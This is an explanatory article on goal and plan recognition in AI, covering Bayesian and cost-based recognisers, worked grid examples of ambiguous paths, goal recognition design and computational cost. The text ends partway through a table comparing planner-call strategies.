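# Ambiguity in Plan and Goal Recognition, and the Cost of Misreading a Teammate's Intentions

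## What does an agent infer when it watches another agent act?

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from some of its actions. Plan recognition is the wider problem of also inferring the steps it has taken, the steps still to come, and how they lead to the goal. People do both constantly and with little effort. A cook who sees a colleague fill a large pot with water guesses that the colleague is making pasta, and frees a burner. The guess can be wrong: if the water was for washing vegetables, nobody needs the burner. Robots and programs that work with people or with each other need some of the same ability. Artificial intelligence researchers have worked on it since the 1970s, for uses that include care of the elderly, workplace safety and the detection of computer intrusions.

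### The parts of the problem

Every case has an observer, which watches, and an observed agent, which acts. The algorithm that the observer uses to reach its conclusion is the recogniser. Meneguzzi and Pereira, in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (2021), define the recogniser's task by four inputs:

- a domain model, which lists the possible actions, what must hold before each one, and what each one changes and costs;
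- an initial state;
- a set of candidate goals;
- a sequence of observations, usually of actions, in the order in which they happened.

A planning problem is much like a goal recognition problem, except that it has a single goal and no observations. A planner searches for actions that reach the goal, whereas a recogniser has some of the actions and must work out which goal they serve. This formulation of goal recognition dates from 2009, and recent work such as *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still uses it.

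*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) illustrates the task with lettered blocks. The candidate goals are towers that spell RED, BED and SAD. The observer sees the agent take D off B and put it down, take E off A and stack it on D, then pick up R and stack it on E. The goal is clearly RED, but until the agent reaches for R, everything it has done serves BED equally well.

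The definition rests on several assumptions. Most versions assume that the true goal is on the list. Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?* (2021), identified 20 assumptions that recur in the field, often unstated. By default, the observed agent never changes its goal, is alone in its environment, and shares the observer's model of the world, including action costs. If the two share a model, the observer can infer the goal by asking what it would be trying to achieve if it made the same moves. This goes wrong when a robot watches a person who does not know that a door is locked. A team violates the assumption that the observed agent is alone, because the observer shares its space and may want to use the same doorway.

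### Activities, plans, goals and intentions

Suppose a neighbour opens her front door, steps out and sets off down the street to buy bread. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021) use a similar example in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* to distinguish the main terms. Activity recognition turns raw data from a camera or a motion sensor into a label such as "opening a door" or "walking". Goal recognition infers from a series of such labels that she wants bread. Plan recognition also infers that she will walk to the bakery, buy a loaf and come home. In *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, Freedman and Zilberstein (2019) say that activity recognition identifies what the agent is doing at the moment, plan recognition what it is doing overall, and intent recognition why it is doing it.

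The boundaries between these terms depend on the level of description. Going to the bakery is a step towards getting bread, but it is also the goal of leaving the house, and getting bread may itself be only a step towards lunch. "Intention" is the least settled of the four. Many authors use it as a synonym for "goal", and at least one group has used it to cover the whole plan. Van-Horenbeke and Peer report that others advise against the term because its definition varies even within one field. The same problem is also called inverse planning, as *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) notes.

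An observer who knows the neighbour's full plan also knows her goal, but Masters and Vered point out that knowing her goal does not always reveal her plan. An observer may know that she wants bread without knowing which street she will take, and a teammate who only has to keep out of her way cares more about the street.

### Who is watching, and how well

In keyhole recognition, the observed agent does not know that anyone is watching, or ignores the observer. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, takes the term from Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981), who contrasted it with intended recognition, where the agent arranges its actions to make its purpose clear. Later authors added a hostile case, obstructed or adversarial recognition, in which the agent hides its actions or performs some to mislead the observer.

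Keyhole recognition is the default because it lets the observer take each action at face value. Meneguzzi and Pereira warn that this leaves many leading recognisers vulnerable to misdirection and to ordinary changes in the observed agent's behaviour. Teammates only partly fit the keyhole assumption, because they sometimes signal to the observer but at other times are too busy to think about who is watching.

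The evidence may be complete, partial or noisy. If the neighbour's plan is to take her purse, leave the house, walk to the bakery and buy a loaf, a complete sequence contains all four actions. A partial one has gaps, perhaps because the only camera is at the front door. A noisy one includes an action that never happened, as when a faulty sensor reports that she started the car. A sequence can be both partial and noisy. The observer may receive all the observations together at the end (offline recognition) or one at a time (online recognition). An agent must use online recognition to help while the task is under way.

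Some researchers also use "noise" to mean real but suboptimal actions. Masters and Vered recommend keeping the word for false observations, because researchers who confuse the two may believe their recogniser handles both when it handles only one.

### From plan libraries to planners

The field began with *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978), which presented BELIEVER, a psychological account of how human observers infer an actor's goal and organise the actions they see into a plan. Most of the programs that followed relied on handwritten plan libraries, which list the known ways of reaching each goal. Kautz gave this approach a logical foundation. In his best-known example, the library holds four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. If the library is complete, an agent who gets a gun must be hunting or robbing a bank. If the agent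 then goes to a bank, the recogniser infers a robbery, because one plan that covers both observations is simpler than two unrelated plans. But a hunter who cashes a cheque on the way to the woods would produce the same observations, so Kautz allowed other evidence to block the conclusion. He also acknowledged that the method suits stereotypical behaviour, for which someone can write down every plan in advance.

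*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a domain model and used a planner, a program that searches for action sequences, to construct plans as needed. A candidate goal remains possible if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the right order. In the paper's example, an agent moves through a building with three possible destinations, and two observed moves rule out one of them. The method could not tell which of the other two was more likely. It also could not handle detours, because if an agent strayed from every optimal plan, the method eliminated all the candidates, including the real goal. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities.

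### Bayes' rule for goals

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Write G for a goal and O for the observations:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)

P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of the observations if the agent has that goal. P(G | O) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observations. P(O) is the same for every goal and only makes the posteriors add up to 1, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

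Suppose the neighbour is going either to the bakery or to the post office, and she turns left at the corner. People going to the bakery turn left there with probability 0.9, and people going to the post office do so with probability 0.3. (These need not add up to 1, because each assumes a different destination.) Multiplying each by an equal prior of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.15. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.60, gives 75% for the bakery and 25% for the post office.

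If the observer knows that she goes to the post office three times as often as to the bakery, the priors become 0.75 for the post office and 0.25 for the bakery. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood then gives 0.225 for both, so after the same left turn each goal has a probability of 50%. Recognisers seldom have such knowledge. Meneguzzi and Pereira found that virtually no approach uses informative priors, although nearly all the probabilistic ones allow for them. A typical recogniser would report 75% for the bakery whether she visits both places equally often or favours the post office. It would report the same 75% if she were going to the library, which is not on its list of goals, because the rule divides all the probability among the listed goals.

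### Noisy rationality

For most tasks, there is no data on how often people choose each action, so designers usually derive the likelihoods from an assumption that an agent prefers lower-cost plans but sometimes deviates. This assumption is called noisy rationality. In its common form, which borrows the Boltzmann distribution from physics, the probability that an agent with goal G follows a plan is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where β is a positive number that the designer sets.

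If two routes to the same goal cost 10 and 12, an agent with β = 1 takes the lower-cost route about 88% of the time, compared with 55% for an agent with β = 0.1. A very large β gives the perfectly efficient agent assumed in 2009. Ramírez and Geffner derive the likelihood of the observations from the difference in cost between complying with them and not complying, which a standard planner can compute.

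Their Noisy Walk example shows the benefit of the softer assumption. An agent starts at the bottom of an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations, A to F, and wanders to E by a path that is not the shortest route to any of them. The 2009 method would reject all six. The probabilistic method ranks A, B and C highest until step 3, C and D after step 7, and E after step 11. It eventually identifies the right destination, but a teammate that acted on the top-ranked destinations at step 3 would have prepared for the wrong place.

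Researchers assume noisy rationality as much for convenience as because agents behave that way. A goal usually has infinitely many plans, since an agent can always add pointless steps, and a recogniser that generates plans needs some basis for ignoring most of them. The assumption is weakest when an agent deviates from efficient behaviour systematically. The Boltzmann form assigns low probability to inefficient behaviour, yet a person may take the scenic route every morning. Efficiency is also normally judged by the observer's standards, so an agent with different preferences can look irrational while being perfectly efficient by its own.

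One response is to learn how agents behave instead of assuming it. The recogniser in *GRAIL* (2026) uses demonstrations to learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each candidate goal, then checks which policy best explains the observed behaviour. It often matched or beat earlier recognisers that used reinforcement learning on optimal, noisy and systematically biased behaviour, particularly when there were few observations. Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (2024), describe a family of methods that do without a hand-written model, and note that many need a simulator or large amounts of training data. Work on explicit models also continues. Zhang, Ip and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), combine probabilities over goals with a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition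 with Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on the standard problem without training them for it, using partial but not noisy observations.

### Accuracy, precision and spread

Three measures recur in the experiments. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal is among those the recogniser returns as most likely. Spread is the average number of goals it returns, usually because they tie for first place. Precision is the share of returned goals that are true. When each problem has exactly one true goal, precision over a whole set of problems equals accuracy divided by spread.

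Accuracy in this sense is a lenient measure, because a recogniser that always returned the entire list of possible goals would score 100%. Ramírez and Geffner's results for Block Words, in which an agent stacks six blocks to spell one of 20 words, show why the measures should be read together. The optimal planner always finds a lowest-cost plan. The greedy planner stops at the first plan it finds, so it is much faster but its costs are unreliable. The precision columns are derived from the other figures.

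| Share of actions observed | Accuracy, optimal | Spread, optimal | Precision, optimal | Accuracy, greedy | Spread, greedy | Precision, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 3.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.23 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.68 |

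With a tenth of the actions, the optimal planner always includes the true word in its answer but leaves six words tied on average, so an observer choosing among them at random would be right about one time in six. With half the actions, the two planners have almost the same precision but make different errors. The optimal planner returns the right word and about one other, so a teammate at least knows to wait. The greedy planner usually returns a single word, and its answer omits the right word nearly half the time.

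The names of these measures can be misleading because papers define them differently. Pereira and colleagues describe accuracy as above but print the textbook formula, true positives plus true negatives divided by all cases. Applied to each candidate separately, that formula would give 90% to a recogniser that chose one wrong word from 20 candidates. Ramírez and Geffner (2009) reported an agreement ratio, which compares the goals that a fast method returns with those that the exact method returns, so a high value does not mean that either method found the true goal.

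Goal recognition can also be wrong when the calculation is correct. In a grid task where the agent carries keys to locked rooms, the optimal planner had exact costs, but its accuracy was only 0.75 when a tenth of the actions were observed. In the remaining cases, the few visible actions fit another goal better than the true one.

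## Why can one path fit several goals, and one goal several paths?

Goal recognition can be ambiguous even when the observer sees every move and knows every cost. Suppose, for example, that an agent starts at (0,0) on a grid and can move one cell north, south, east or west at a cost of 1 per move. It is heading for one of two goals. Goal A is at (4,0), and the only shortest path to it is four moves east. Goal B is at (4,4), and any sequence of four moves east and four moves north is a shortest path to it, which gives 70 shortest paths. The observer initially considers the two goals equally likely, then sees the agent move east twice.

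Those two moves begin the only shortest path to A and some of the shortest paths to B. They form a non-distinctive prefix, an opening that fits efficient plans for more than one goal. How much they should shift the observer's belief towards A depends on the recogniser.

### Three readings of two moves

Both goals pass the 2009 consistency test, because each has an optimal plan that contains the observed moves. An observer who must choose between them needs another rule. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) list several from earlier work: choose the goal that is easiest for the agent to reach, choose the one worth most to the agent, or prepare for whichever goal would be worst for the observer. These rules break the tie without any further evidence about what the agent wants.

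Ramírez and Geffner's probabilistic recogniser compares two costs for each goal G. One, c(G,O), is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed moves O. The other, c(G,¬O), is the cost of the cheapest plan that leaves out at least one of them. The cost difference and the likelihood are:

Δ(G,O) = c(G,O) − c(G,¬O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ(G,O)))

For A, the lowest-cost plan with the two moves costs 4. To avoid either move, the agent must step off the bottom row and later step back, which raises the plan's cost to 6, so the difference is −2. For B, the lowest-cost plan costs 8 with or without the two moves, so the difference is 0. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.88 for A and 0.50 for B. Dividing 0.88 by the sum of the two likelihoods gives A a posterior of 64%.

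A recogniser could instead assume that the agent picks one of the shortest paths to its goal at random. An agent bound for A is then certain to move east twice. An agent bound for B still has two moves east and four moves north to make from (2,0). These can come in any order, so 15 of the 70 shortest paths to B start with two moves east. The likelihood for B is 15/70, or 3/14, and the posterior for A is 1 / (1 + 3/14) = 14/17, or 82%.

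The gap widens if the agent keeps going east:

| Moves east so far | Shortest paths to B that begin this way | Consistency test | A, by cost difference (β = 1) | A, by random shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | tie | 64% | 67% |
| 2 | 15 | tie | 64% | 82% |
| 3 | 5 | tie | 64% | 93% |
| 4 | 1 | tie | 64% | 99% |

The cost-difference figure reaches 64% at the first move and stays there because avoiding an observed move on the way to A adds two moves, whether the agent avoids the only move observed so far or any one of four. An agent bound for B always has another path of the same length. The path-counting figure rises because each move east eliminates more of B's paths.

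A recogniser that counts paths must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Masters and Vered point out that papers often leave it unclear whether the priors stay fixed or change after each observation. If the observer takes the 67% from the first move as a new prior and then applies the likelihood of both moves together, it counts the first move twice and gives A a probability of 90% instead of 82%.

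### What the best plan leaves out

No value of β makes the two probabilistic recognisers agree. As β grows, the likelihood for A approaches 1, but the likelihood for B stays at 0.50 because its cost difference is zero, so the cost-difference formula never gives A more than 67% after two moves east. With β = 0.1, the value Masters and Sardina used in their main experiments, it gives 52%.

The formula scores each goal by comparing its best plan that includes the observed moves with its best plan that doesn't, but it does not count the plans of each kind. On the grid, 15 paths to B include the two moves and 55 do not, yet the formula treats the two cases as equally likely. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this with an example in which a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations. The observations should have a probability of one in four, but the formula gives one in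 two. They consider the approximation reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones and when the best plans with and without the observations are unique or differ in cost. The second condition rarely holds on open grids.

Masters and Sardina give a starker example, in which an agent walks north towards three possible goals. The goal straight ahead has one shortest path, another has only two because of an obstacle, and the third has 3,003. The formula gives the goal straight ahead the highest probability because it has only one shortest path. It gives the other two goals the same probability, because shortest paths beyond the second make no difference to the result. Yet an agent choosing at random among shortest paths would be far more likely to make the observed moves if it had two to choose from than if it had 3,003.

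Adding up the probabilities of all plans can fail if the agent may retrace its steps, because the total can grow without limit. On an open grid, the number of routes grows almost fourfold with each extra move, while at β = 1 the weight of each route falls by a factor of only 2.7. To keep the total finite, a recogniser needs a larger β or a rule that excludes most routes, such as counting only the shortest.

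Counting paths also requires an assumption about how the agent chooses among them. The 82% is correct only if all 70 paths to B are equally likely. If the agent dislikes turning, it will take one of two paths to B, either four moves east and then four north or the reverse. Only one of these begins with two moves east, so the posterior for A is 67%, and it stays there through the fourth move. The 82% is therefore no more the true answer than 64% is, because an observer who has never seen this agent before has little reason to assume that it is equally likely to take any of the equally good routes.

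Comparing path costs can break a tie that counting paths leaves. Masters and Sardina describe a passenger who boards the London Underground's Circle Line at Edgware Road and is later seen at Great Portland Street. The passenger may be going to King's Cross, Moorgate or Liverpool Street, all further along the line. The shortest route to each passes through Great Portland Street, so counting paths gives a three-way tie if the passenger always takes the shortest route. The cost-difference formula ranks King's Cross first, because going there the other way round the loop would add the most to the journey. Masters and Sardina doubt that this conclusion is sound and suggest that the choice of method should depend on the application. The tie is more useful to a teammate who needs to prepare for every possible stop.

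Goals that don't involve navigation can also be reached in several ways. To cook pasta, a person can fill the saucepan before or after opening the packet, with the same effort either way. Five independent steps can be done in 120 different orders. An observer who expects one order may mistake another for a different plan.

### When one goal lies on the way to another

A and B are also ambiguous because the cell that holds A is on a shortest path to B. Masters and Sardina analyse a simpler version of the cost difference, which subtracts the lowest cost of any plan from the lowest cost of a plan that includes the observations. They prove that it gives the same value as the full formula unless every optimal path to a goal contains the observations, as is the case for A. Under the simpler version, both goals have a difference of zero after two moves east, so they tie again.

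In navigation, the simpler version also ranks the goals without regard to how the agent reached its present location. The shortest route to a goal through the observed locations consists of the part up to the present location and the part from there to the goal. The first part is the same length for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares them. Each goal is therefore ranked by its distance from the agent's present location minus its distance from the start, and lower results rank higher. In an airport, the goals would rank the same whether the agent had wandered past every gate or walked straight to its present location.

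At the start, B is four moves further away than A. From anywhere else on the grid, it is at most four moves further, because the agent could always go to A and continue to B. By this measure, A can tie with B but never rank above it, even when the agent is standing on A. Masters and Sardina's formula for the distance within which a goal must be the most probable gives 4 for B and 0 for A. An observer using this recogniser can therefore become confident of B but never of A, whatever route the agent takes.

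### How long can a goal stay hidden?

Worst-case distinctiveness describes a whole environment rather than one set of observations. It is the greatest number of steps that an efficient agent can take before its goal must become clear. When actions differ in cost, researchers use the cost of the path instead. On the grid it is 4, because an agent can go east four times, as far as A's cell, and still be on a shortest path to B. Keren, Gal and Karpas give an airport example with the same value in *Goal Recognition Design*. A passenger enters a terminal with domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other, and can walk four steps to the far wall before turning towards either. Researchers devised the measure to guide layout changes that make goals clear sooner.

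The figure of 4 assumes that agents waste no moves. If each agent may waste up to two, the worst case on the grid rises to 6. An agent can reach A in six moves by going north, east four times and south, and it could still have been heading for B, which it can reach in ten moves within the same allowance. Keren and colleagues describe how an agent can deliberately exploit this slack. A passenger with four moves to spare can walk all the way to the wrong gates before revealing the right ones. Chance can also obscure an agent's goal. If the floor is slippery and a fifth of all moves end in a cell the agent did not intend, an observer can no longer tell from one step to the right that the agent wants to go right.

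A worst case may also be rare. Only one of B's 70 shortest paths begins with four moves east, so an agent choosing among them at random takes it about 1.4% of the time. Keren and colleagues discuss an expected-case version that weights the goals by their prior probabilities. A teammate deciding whether to wait or ask a question also needs an average, but must start from a particular pair of possible plans.

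The expected divergence point provides it. It is the average number of steps until an agent following one policy does something that another policy would never do. Write π₁ for the policy that the agent follows, π₂ for the policy it might be mistaken for, and D(s) for the expected number of steps from state s, counting the step that tells them apart. D can be computed with a Bellman update, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

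D(s) = 1 + Σₐ π₁(a | s) × Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × D(s′)

The outer sum includes only actions a that π₂ might also take in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. The 1 counts the agent's next step, which it always takes, and the count continues only if that step fits both policies.

Let π₁ be a random shortest path to B and π₂ the path to A. We calculate D backwards along the bottom row. An agent bound for A would stop at (4,0), so a further move reveals that the agent is going to B, and D = 1. At (3,0), an agent bound for B has one move east and four moves north left, so it goes east with probability 1/5, and D = 1 + 1/5 × 1 = 1.2. The same step gives 1 + 2/6 × 1.2 = 1.4 at (2,0), 1 + 3/7 × 1.4 = 1.6 at (1,0) and 1 + 4/8 × 1.6 = 1.8 at the start. An agent bound for B therefore leaves A's path after 1.8 moves on average. If it has already gone east twice, the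 observer can expect to wait another 1.4 moves.

An agent going to A never rules out B before it stops, because it moves east four times and each move could belong to a shortest path to B. The measure is asymmetric because it averages over the actions taken under one policy and depends on whether each is possible under the other. Every move on the way to A is possible under the policy for B, whereas nearly everything an agent going to B might do is impossible under the policy for A. An observer can therefore expect to rule out A quickly if the agent is going to B, but the absence of a move that rules out A is only weak evidence for A at first. If the observer counts paths, one move east raises the probability of A to 67% and four moves raise it to 99%, although B remains possible throughout.

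The word "never" is too strict in practice, because under noisy rationality every action has some probability, so two policies would never diverge. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) adapted the measure for a recogniser by using a probability threshold instead. They trained a policy for each goal and treated a policy as contradicted when it gave the observed action a probability of 0.1 or less. They compared this divergence measure with two other measures of their own and with Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser. The comparison used ten problems in each of three domains, with candidate goals deliberately placed close together.

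On a navigation grid, with every action observed, the divergence measure had a precision of 0.53. Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser had 0.69, and a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares action probabilities along the whole sequence, had 1.00. The divergence measure found the true goal in nine of the ten problems, but it returned 17 goals in all. Amado and colleagues attribute this to the many equally good routes on a grid. An agent bound for B, for example, would make the four moves to A with probabilities of 0.50, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.20. None is as low as the threshold of 0.1, so B remains a candidate and the two goals tie. Their product is only 1/70, but a test that examines one action at a time misses this accumulated evidence.

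The order reversed on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs move between pegs. The divergence measure had a precision of 0.83 there, against 0.48 for Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser. Amado and colleagues note that many actions in the puzzle appear in plans for different goals, which makes it hard for a recogniser based on plan costs to tell those goals apart. Each domain had ten problems, so the exact figures matter less than the evidence that a recogniser that handles one source of ambiguity well may do badly with another.

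### Routes in open space

Some of the ambiguity comes from restricting movement to a grid. If the agent can move in any direction, the only shortest path to B is the diagonal, and going two units east first makes the trip 6.5 units long instead of 5.7. The simpler cost difference, with β = 1, then gives A a probability of 62%. That is close to the 64% on the grid, but there A is favored because leaving its only shortest path makes the trip longer, whereas in open space A is favored because going east is a detour on the way to B.

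Exact ties are rare in open space, but infinitely many routes come within any small extra distance of the shortest one. This undermines the comparison between plans that include the observations and plans that do not. Masters and Sardina report that critics have called the comparison meaningless in continuous space, because a route can avoid an observed path by an immeasurably small distance and be almost no longer. An agent going to A could shift sideways by a millimetre, and the difference of −2 that favoured A on the grid would shrink to almost nothing.

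One response is to compare the observed positions with a sample of routes. Tesch, Amado and Meneguzzi (2023), in *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space*, compute k routes to each goal in advance. As the agent moves, their recogniser measures how far each observed position is from where the agent would have been on each route at that time. If d is the average distance from a route, that route scores 1 − exp(−1/d). A route one unit away scores 0.63, and a route five units away scores 0.18. A goal's score is the average score of its k routes.

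Averaging a goal's scores across routes allows for alternatives, but it can penalise a goal for having them. Suppose an agent follows one of five sampled routes to B almost exactly, and that route scores 0.99. If the other four go round the far side of a building and score 0.20 each, the average is 0.36. A rival goal whose routes all pass nearby and score 0.50 each would rank above B. Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, therefore score each goal by its best-matching route in continuous domains.

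Scoring only the best match brings back the difficulty with the cost-difference formula. If the recogniser's sample included all 70 shortest paths to B, two moves east would fit B perfectly, and B would tie with A. Averaging over the paths would favour A, because most of B's paths have turned north by then. Taking the best match avoids marking down a goal because the agent took an unusual route to it, but loses information about how unusual the route is, some of which averaging preserves. Neither method is right in general unless the sample reflects how often agents take each route.

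The 2026 method also switches the recogniser to comparing path signatures. A path signature is a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the shape of a route. The first-level numbers give the total displacement in each direction, and the second-level numbers depend on the order of the movements. One second-level number is the integral of x dy, which adds up how far east the agent is while it moves north. If an agent goes to B by moving east four times and then north four times, this number is 4 × 4 = 16. If it goes north first, the number is 0, and for the straight diagonal it is 8. All three routes have the same start and end, so their first-level numbers are the same. The signature does not depend on speed, so a slow walk and a fast walk along the same line have the same signature.

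Two routes that differ by a slight wobble have slightly different signatures, so without further processing they would count as separate routes. Tesch and his co-authors arrange the sampled routes in a tree, store the signature of each successive prefix, and merge branches whose signatures are nearly the same. On one map from the video game StarCraft, two goals share a branch until the final fork. Such a branch is the continuous-space equivalent of a non-distinctive prefix, but it covers a family of similar routes instead of one exact sequence of moves. An optional step, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses the observed sequence to align it with each branch, which helps when the agent moves at an unexpected speed or some observations are missing.

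On the StarCraft maps, with seven candidate goals and incomplete journeys, the method identified the true goal 50.7% of the time without time warping and 53.6% with it, compared with 47.9% for the 2023 method. These averages cover early and late stages of each journey, and random guessing would score 14%. The paper also reports an accuracy of 86.7%, but that figure uses the textbook formula, which judges each candidate separately. A teammate acting on the method's single answer would still be wrong nearly half the time. Comparing shapes helped less in discrete domains, where the states were strings of ones and zeros with no geometry. Merging made the results worse there, and the researchers went back to averaging over routes.

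### The right goal and the wrong route

Suppose the agent on the grid has moved east twice and a reliable source confirms that it is going to B. The goal is now certain, but 15 shortest paths remain. If the agent picks one of them at random, three moves later it has a 60% chance of being at (3,2), 20% at (2,3) and 20% at (4,1). A teammate who plans around the most likely cell will be wrong two times in five. If the teammate instead asks a planner for a shortest path to B and expects the agent to follow all of it, that prediction will be right one time in 15.

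Standard measures of goal recognition would miss this error because they check only the destination. More work on identifying goals would not reduce it either. To cross the agent's path, the teammate needs the probability that the agent will enter a given cell at a given time, summed over all routes and goals.

That calculation can also show that uncertainty about the goal does not matter. After two moves east, path counting gives A a probability of 14/17 and B 3/17. An agent bound for A will certainly enter (3,0) next, and an agent bound for B will do so with probability 1/3, so the overall probability that the agent enters (3,0) next is 15/17, or about 88%. A teammate that only wants to know whether to keep that cell clear already has a fairly good answer and could skip working out the destination.

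### Ambiguity that the observer brings

All the figures so far depend on assumptions about the agent, and a false assumption can make clear behaviour look ambiguous or ambiguous behaviour look clear. Suppose the agent is going to A, moves east twice, then detours north to avoid a puddle. A recogniser that counts only shortest paths eliminates A and reports B with certainty. When the agent turns south to rejoin the bottom row, the recogniser eliminates B as well and has no goals left.

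The cost-difference formula is less strict. With β = 1, it lowers A, the true goal, to 19% after the step north but doesn't rule it out. The agent then goes east twice and south once, and arrives at A. By then the detour has added two moves to the trip to A, but it would have added two moves to a trip to B as well, so the formula gives each goal 50%. The observer has lost the small advantage for A that it had at the first move, because of a single puddle.

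False beliefs cause a different error. Suppose an agent bound for B wrongly believes that a wall blocks every way north before the fourth column. It will go east four times before turning, which is sensible given what it believes. An observer who counts shortest paths and assumes that the agent knows the map will raise its estimate for A from 67% to 82%, then to 93% and 99%. Each new observation, though accurate, makes the observer more confident of the wrong goal until the agent turns on the fifth move.

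Masters and Vered note that an observer whose model differs from the agent's has to represent the agent's beliefs separately. Doing so makes the observer's estimate more accurate but less confident. If the observer allows a one-in-ten chance that an agent bound for B believes in the wall, the probability of goal A after four moves east is 90% instead of 99%. The behaviour now has two good explanations, a correct belief with goal A or a false belief with goal B, and the first four moves don't distinguish between them.

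The agent's real goal may also be missing from the observer's list. Suppose the agent is going to C, at (7,0), which the observer has not considered. The first four moves look like a trip to A. On the fifth, the agent passes A, and the path-counting recogniser rules out every goal on its list. The cost-difference formula gives A and B 50% each, because both trips would now be two moves longer than necessary. An observer who sees only the posteriors cannot distinguish this from a case in which both goals fit well. The problem is visible in the likelihoods before Bayes' rule rescales them, since both are only 0.12 after the fifth move and 0.02 after the sixth.

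More observations of the same journey help if the candidate goals require different behaviour later on. An agent bound for B must eventually turn north, and usually does so soon. An agent going to C will lower the likelihoods of both listed goals, but the observer cannot learn from this where C is. If the agent is heading for A, watching longer does not separate A from B until it stops, because every move towards A is also a sensible move towards B. When it does stop, the observer must decide whether it has arrived or is resting.

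An observer can learn from records of earlier journeys that the agent visits B more often, dislikes turning or regularly avoids a wall that is not there. Each of these would change the likelihoods or the priors. But if the agent chooses at random whenever two moves are equally good, even a perfect record would only confirm the 60% chance of finding it at (3,2), because the agent has not yet made the choice that the observer is trying to predict.

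## How much computation does accurate recognition take?

A computer can find every shortest path on the small grid in the previous section almost instantly. Most recognition problems are much larger. A warehouse described by 30 true-or-false facts, such as whether a certain door is open, has more than a billion possible states. A recogniser that compares plan costs has to search a space like this for every candidate goal. If it stops early or relies on rough estimates, it may rank the wrong goal first even when the observations favour the right one.

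### As hard as planning

Classical planning assumes a known initial state and actions with predictable effects. Even so, it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, however long the computation takes. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Part of the difficulty is that a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi takes a few lines to describe, but with 20 discs its shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

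Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, prove that recognition by comparing the costs of optimal plans is also PSPACE-complete. It requires the lowest cost of reaching each goal, and finding that cost is itself a planning problem. Including the observations keeps the problem in the same complexity class, because they can be encoded in an ordinary planning problem, as Ramírez and Geffner had shown. Their translation gives each observed action an extra effect, which records that the action has happened in its proper place in the sequence. If the goal also requires the last record to be present, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the full observed sequence, and if it requires that record to be absent, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that does not.

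This result describes the worst case. Finding the shortest route on a map is easy, because the map already lists every location, and many larger problems have a structure that planners can exploit. The proof also covers only recognisers that compare optimal costs. A recogniser that uses another rule may avoid the difficulty, though it may also give different answers.

### Counting planner calls

An observer has to update its answer whenever its teammate acts. Ramírez and Geffner's probabilistic recogniser needs two new plans per goal each time, one for each of the plan costs it compares. With 20 goals and 15 observations, that makes 2 × 20 × 15 = 600 planner calls. Later calls tend to be harder because the planner has to fit more observations into each plan.

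Goal mirroring, which Vered, Kaminka and Biham introduced in 2016, finds the best plan for each goal once, at the start. After each observation, it makes one call per goal to find the lowest-cost way to finish from the agent's latest state, then adds the cost of what the agent has already done. With 20 goals and 15 observations, this takes 20 × 15 + 20 = 320 calls. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, ran both methods on a made-up case in a smart flat with four candidate goals. Both gave identical probabilities after every move, so the extra calls did not improve recognition in that case.

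They can matter elsewhere. Goal mirroring uses the simpler cost difference described in the previous section, which leaves A and B tied after two moves east on the grid, whereas the full formula favours A. Planning onward also requires the observer to know the agent's current state, which may be impossible if the observer has missed some actions.

### Skipping calls and dropping goals

Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, further reduced the number of calls to the planner with two rules. The first keeps the existing plans as long as the agent's new position is closer to the predicted path for the leading goal than to the path for any other goal. The second permanently drops a goal when the angle between the agent's latest movement and the planned path to that goal exceeds 120 degrees. They tested the rules on 220 three-dimensional navigation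 problems with about ten candidate goals each, and gave the planner at most one second per call.

| Method | Planner calls | Planning time | True goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replan after every observation | 265 | 105 s | 20.2% |
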